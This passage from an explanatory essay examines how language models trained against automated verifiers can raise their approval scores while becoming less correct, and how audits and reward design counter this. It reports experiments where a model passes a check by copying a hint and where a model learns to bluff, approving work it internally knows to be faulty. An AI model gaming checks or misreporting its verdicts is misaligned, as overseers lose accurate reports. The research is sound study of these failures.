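Training with labelled examples, three votes per item and a strong penalty gave a score of 74.8% after 100 steps. A weaker penalty raised it to 75.6%, probably because the strong penalty had also suppressed deserved approvals. Adding the verdicts on recent answers raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

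The safeguards therefore turned a large loss into a gain of about three points, much less than the gain from either outside judge. The protected runs lasted only 100 steps, compared with 400 for the unprotected run, so the safeguards had less time to fail. Of the four safeguards, only the labelled examples bring in information from outside the model.

### Judges that share the author's mistakes

A different model is a better judge if it makes different mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. They compared models judging their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as Qwen3) and answers from other families. Their measure of a judge's usefulness is

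gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. About 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points. If the judge accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, the gain is only 3 points. In a follow-up test, models made up to ten attempts at an answer, stopping when the judge accepted one. The gain calculated this way predicted well how much their accuracy improved.

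Models gained least when they judged their own answers and most when models from other families judged them. Even across families, a judge accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled those it was checking. The comparison included general-purpose models of up to 72 billion parameters, most of them much weaker than today's best. The similarity also may not have caused the errors, but the result fits Dash and colleagues' explanation for overrated answers.

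Models that were more accurate on the tasks were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Training the Qwen models to reason had a similar effect, although it made them considerably more useful for checking other families' answers. One reason may be that modern reasoning models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers but only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. If a model misses an error in this first check, it is likely to miss it again in a second.

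Using several model families reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Gupta and Joshi found that nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula for clustered outcomes, this implies an average correlation of about 0.44 between the models. At that correlation, a hundred models would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes. A panel can therefore correct mistakes peculiar to one model, but developers can't correct mistakes the models share by adding more of them.

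### When approval rises and correctness falls

Even a fixed verifier can make a model worse while every available measure improves. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this mathematically. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training on the results of automated checks. If the verifier accepts a share *p* of a model's outputs, a share *q* of the accepted outputs is wrong, and the verifier never rejects correct work, then

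correctness = p × (1 − q)

Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of outputs before training and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all outputs are both accepted and correct. If training raises acceptance to 90% but half of the accepted outputs are now wrong, that share falls to 45%. The reward still rises by half, because it depends only on the acceptance rate *p*.

At any moment, correctness falls if the loss from a growing *q* is larger than the gain from a growing *p*:

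p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p)

Moya and colleagues identify two forces that affect *q*. First, a model learns from its own outputs, so the more common accepted errors already are, the more training reinforces them. Second, changes that make correct outputs likelier than rejected ones can also favour accepted errors, so that learning the task also teaches the model to make those errors. The same changes can instead make accepted errors less likely, in which case *q* may fall.

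In the simplest case, a model has one correct answer, one wrong answer that passes the check and one answer that fails, and it can adjust the probability of each separately. The share of errors among accepted answers grows exactly when the wrong answer that passes is more common than the correct one. In a slightly more complex simulation, the outcome also depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

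Better record-keeping can't solve this. Suppose two training runs use the same model, prompts and verifier, but every accepted output is correct in one run and a third are wrong in the other. If the verifier gives the same scores in both, the models change in the same way and the records are identical. An alarm based only on those records would sound in both runs or in neither. An adjustment based only on the records also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, because one that helps in one run may do harm in another with identical records.

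This proof rules out a general guarantee, but a developer who knows something about the task may still notice a problem. For example, the majority-vote collapse came with a sudden jump in reward and identical answers to unrelated questions. A slow increase in plausible mistakes would not produce such signs.

Audits provide the missing information by revealing whether some of the accepted outputs are actually correct. Moya and colleagues use them to correct training in three steps:

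1. For each audited output that turns out to be wrong, they calculate how to adjust the model so that it becomes less likely.
2. They remove the part of this adjustment that would immediately change the overall acceptance rate.
3. They apply what remains alongside the usual update from the verifier's rewards.

The second step matters because correct and incorrect outputs often have much in common, so suppressing errors can also suppress good work. This step keeps total acceptance unchanged, so any probability taken from accepted errors goes to accepted correct answers. In one simulation, the adjustment without this step initially reduced both accepted errors and accepted correct answers. When developers audit only some outputs, they can give each error they find more weight to account for errors in the unaudited outputs. If each output has a one-in-four chance of being audited, each error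 found counts four times.

The researchers tested the method on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which the last two digits were right but the earlier ones were wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

| Training | Outputs that were correct |
|---|---|
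| Verifier only | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted output | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted outputs | 95.2% |

The model trained without audits had 99.4% of its outputs accepted, and nearly 98% of the accepted ones were wrong. Audits reversed the result, but under favourable conditions, with one obvious shortcut, audits that were always right, and a verifier that stayed the same throughout. The mathematical guarantee also requires the audits to cover the errors the model makes as it changes, so an audit set collected before training might miss new ones. The guarantee doesn't apply to a verifier retrained on its own labels, whose mistakes change from round to round.

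### The case that models can teach themselves

The optimistic case allows for a fallible verifier, provided each round produces better labels than the last. There are good reasons to expect this on some tasks. Checking a completed Sudoku is much quicker than solving one, and Lu and colleagues found that verification generally helped more in mathematics and logic than in tasks that depend on recalling facts. Rereading an unfamiliar answer to a factual question doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

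Checking a criticism can also be easier than finding a fault, as Leike argued about software bugs. A verifier might find a subtle gap in only one of 64 readings, but once it has pointed to the gap, another model may easily confirm it. Training on the result teaches the next verifier to find such gaps in one reading, and its own 64 readings can then find still subtler ones. DeepSeek's automatic labels use this idea: with more computation, a model can produce labels that are better than the same model's verdict from a single reading.

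This argument is stronger for finding faults than for approving work. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the example of a short Python function that calculates a term in a sequence but subtracts 2 where it should subtract 1. A model that calls the function faulty can prove it with an input for which the function returns 7 instead of 9, but a finite set of tests generally cannot confirm a claim that a function is correct.

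A reward that pays for both verdicts may therefore teach a model to approve everything. Suppose "correct" always pays *b* points, while a claim of a bug pays *r* points only if the model's example exposes the bug, which happens a share *s* of the time. As a first approximation, the model keeps reporting bugs if

s × r / b > 1

If examples work 70% of the time and "correct" earns 1 point, a confirmed bug has to earn more than 1.43 points. Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models on code, logic and school mathematics, and no run above this threshold ended in the collapse they were looking for. Some runs slightly below it also recovered, because the models got better at producing valid examples before they stopped attempting them. But setting the reward for bugs too high caused the opposite error. When it was three times the reward for "correct", two code models labelled about half of the correct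 programs as faulty.

In one logic task, the researchers could still read the right verdict from the internal activity of a model that had learned to bluff. At least part of the failure therefore came from what the reward had taught the model to report, rather than from an inability to work out the answer. A better-designed reward might recover knowledge that a model already has, but it wouldn't help with a fault that the model can't recognise at all.

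The most ambitious proposal is to let the verifier and the answering model improve together. The Qwen team argues that verifiers have to evolve as the models they check find new shortcuts. *TRUER* describes two recent methods that do this. CoVerRL trains a verifier on examples derived from majority votes, then uses it to filter later votes. TTRL-CoCoV trains a verifier on questions where the majority is large, then uses it to choose labels where the vote is close. These methods could work well if confident answers are usually right and mistakes on hard questions resemble those on easy ones. But the verifier's training labels still come from the model's consensus, so both models can miss a confident mistake that they share.

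### How much outside information the loop has needed

The successful experiments used more outside information than the term "self-training" suggests, and some of it came from training done before the self-training began. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models trained with very few examples, with wrong labels or with rewards from their own outputs. Qwen models improved in mathematics and science under all three conditions. Llama models generally did not, and neither did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in training text. Some of the Qwen models had already trained on about a trillion extra tokens (word fragments) of mathematical material.

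Before training, the models that later improved were more likely to write steps that logically supported their answers. The variety of their answers did not reliably predict improvement by itself. When Rahman and colleagues first trained a small Llama model on more mathematical text and on worked examples of reasoning, it then improved in all three settings where it had previously failed. Weak rewards seem to have helped models more reliably use knowledge they already had, rather than giving them knowledge they lacked.

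This makes the early success of majority voting harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier findings that random or incorrect rewards sometimes improve a model as much as correct ones. Shafayat and colleagues used a Qwen model with extra mathematical training, so some of the gain may not have come from the information in the votes.

That experiment computed its rewards without known correct answers, but someone still had to know when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues suggest checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the version that does best. With 500 such problems and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about four points either way, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a new kind of error that affects one answer in a hundred.

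Audits can put an upper limit on the rate of rarer errors if they sample the model's current outputs. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen accepted outputs and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. They would have to repeat the audit as training changes the model, but teams in many fields could manage that.

Correcting the model takes many more labels than measuring its error rate. Suppose a training run produces 200,000 accepted outputs and experts audit a quarter of them, the same share as in the digit experiment. The ten experts in the earlier example, who together complete 8,000 reviews a year, would need more than six years to audit those 50,000 outputs. A smaller share might be enough if the audits targeted the outputs most likely to be wrong, but Moya and colleagues leave how to choose them to future work.

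Easy checks may be most tempting where audits are hardest. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) find that the easier a verdict is to obtain, the less it tends to reveal about the task. For example, a robot's own measure of uncertainty is readily available, but it describes the robot's model and is only indirect evidence of whether a cup reached the shelf. A person can check the shelf a moment later, whereas the results of a ten-year plan take years to appear.
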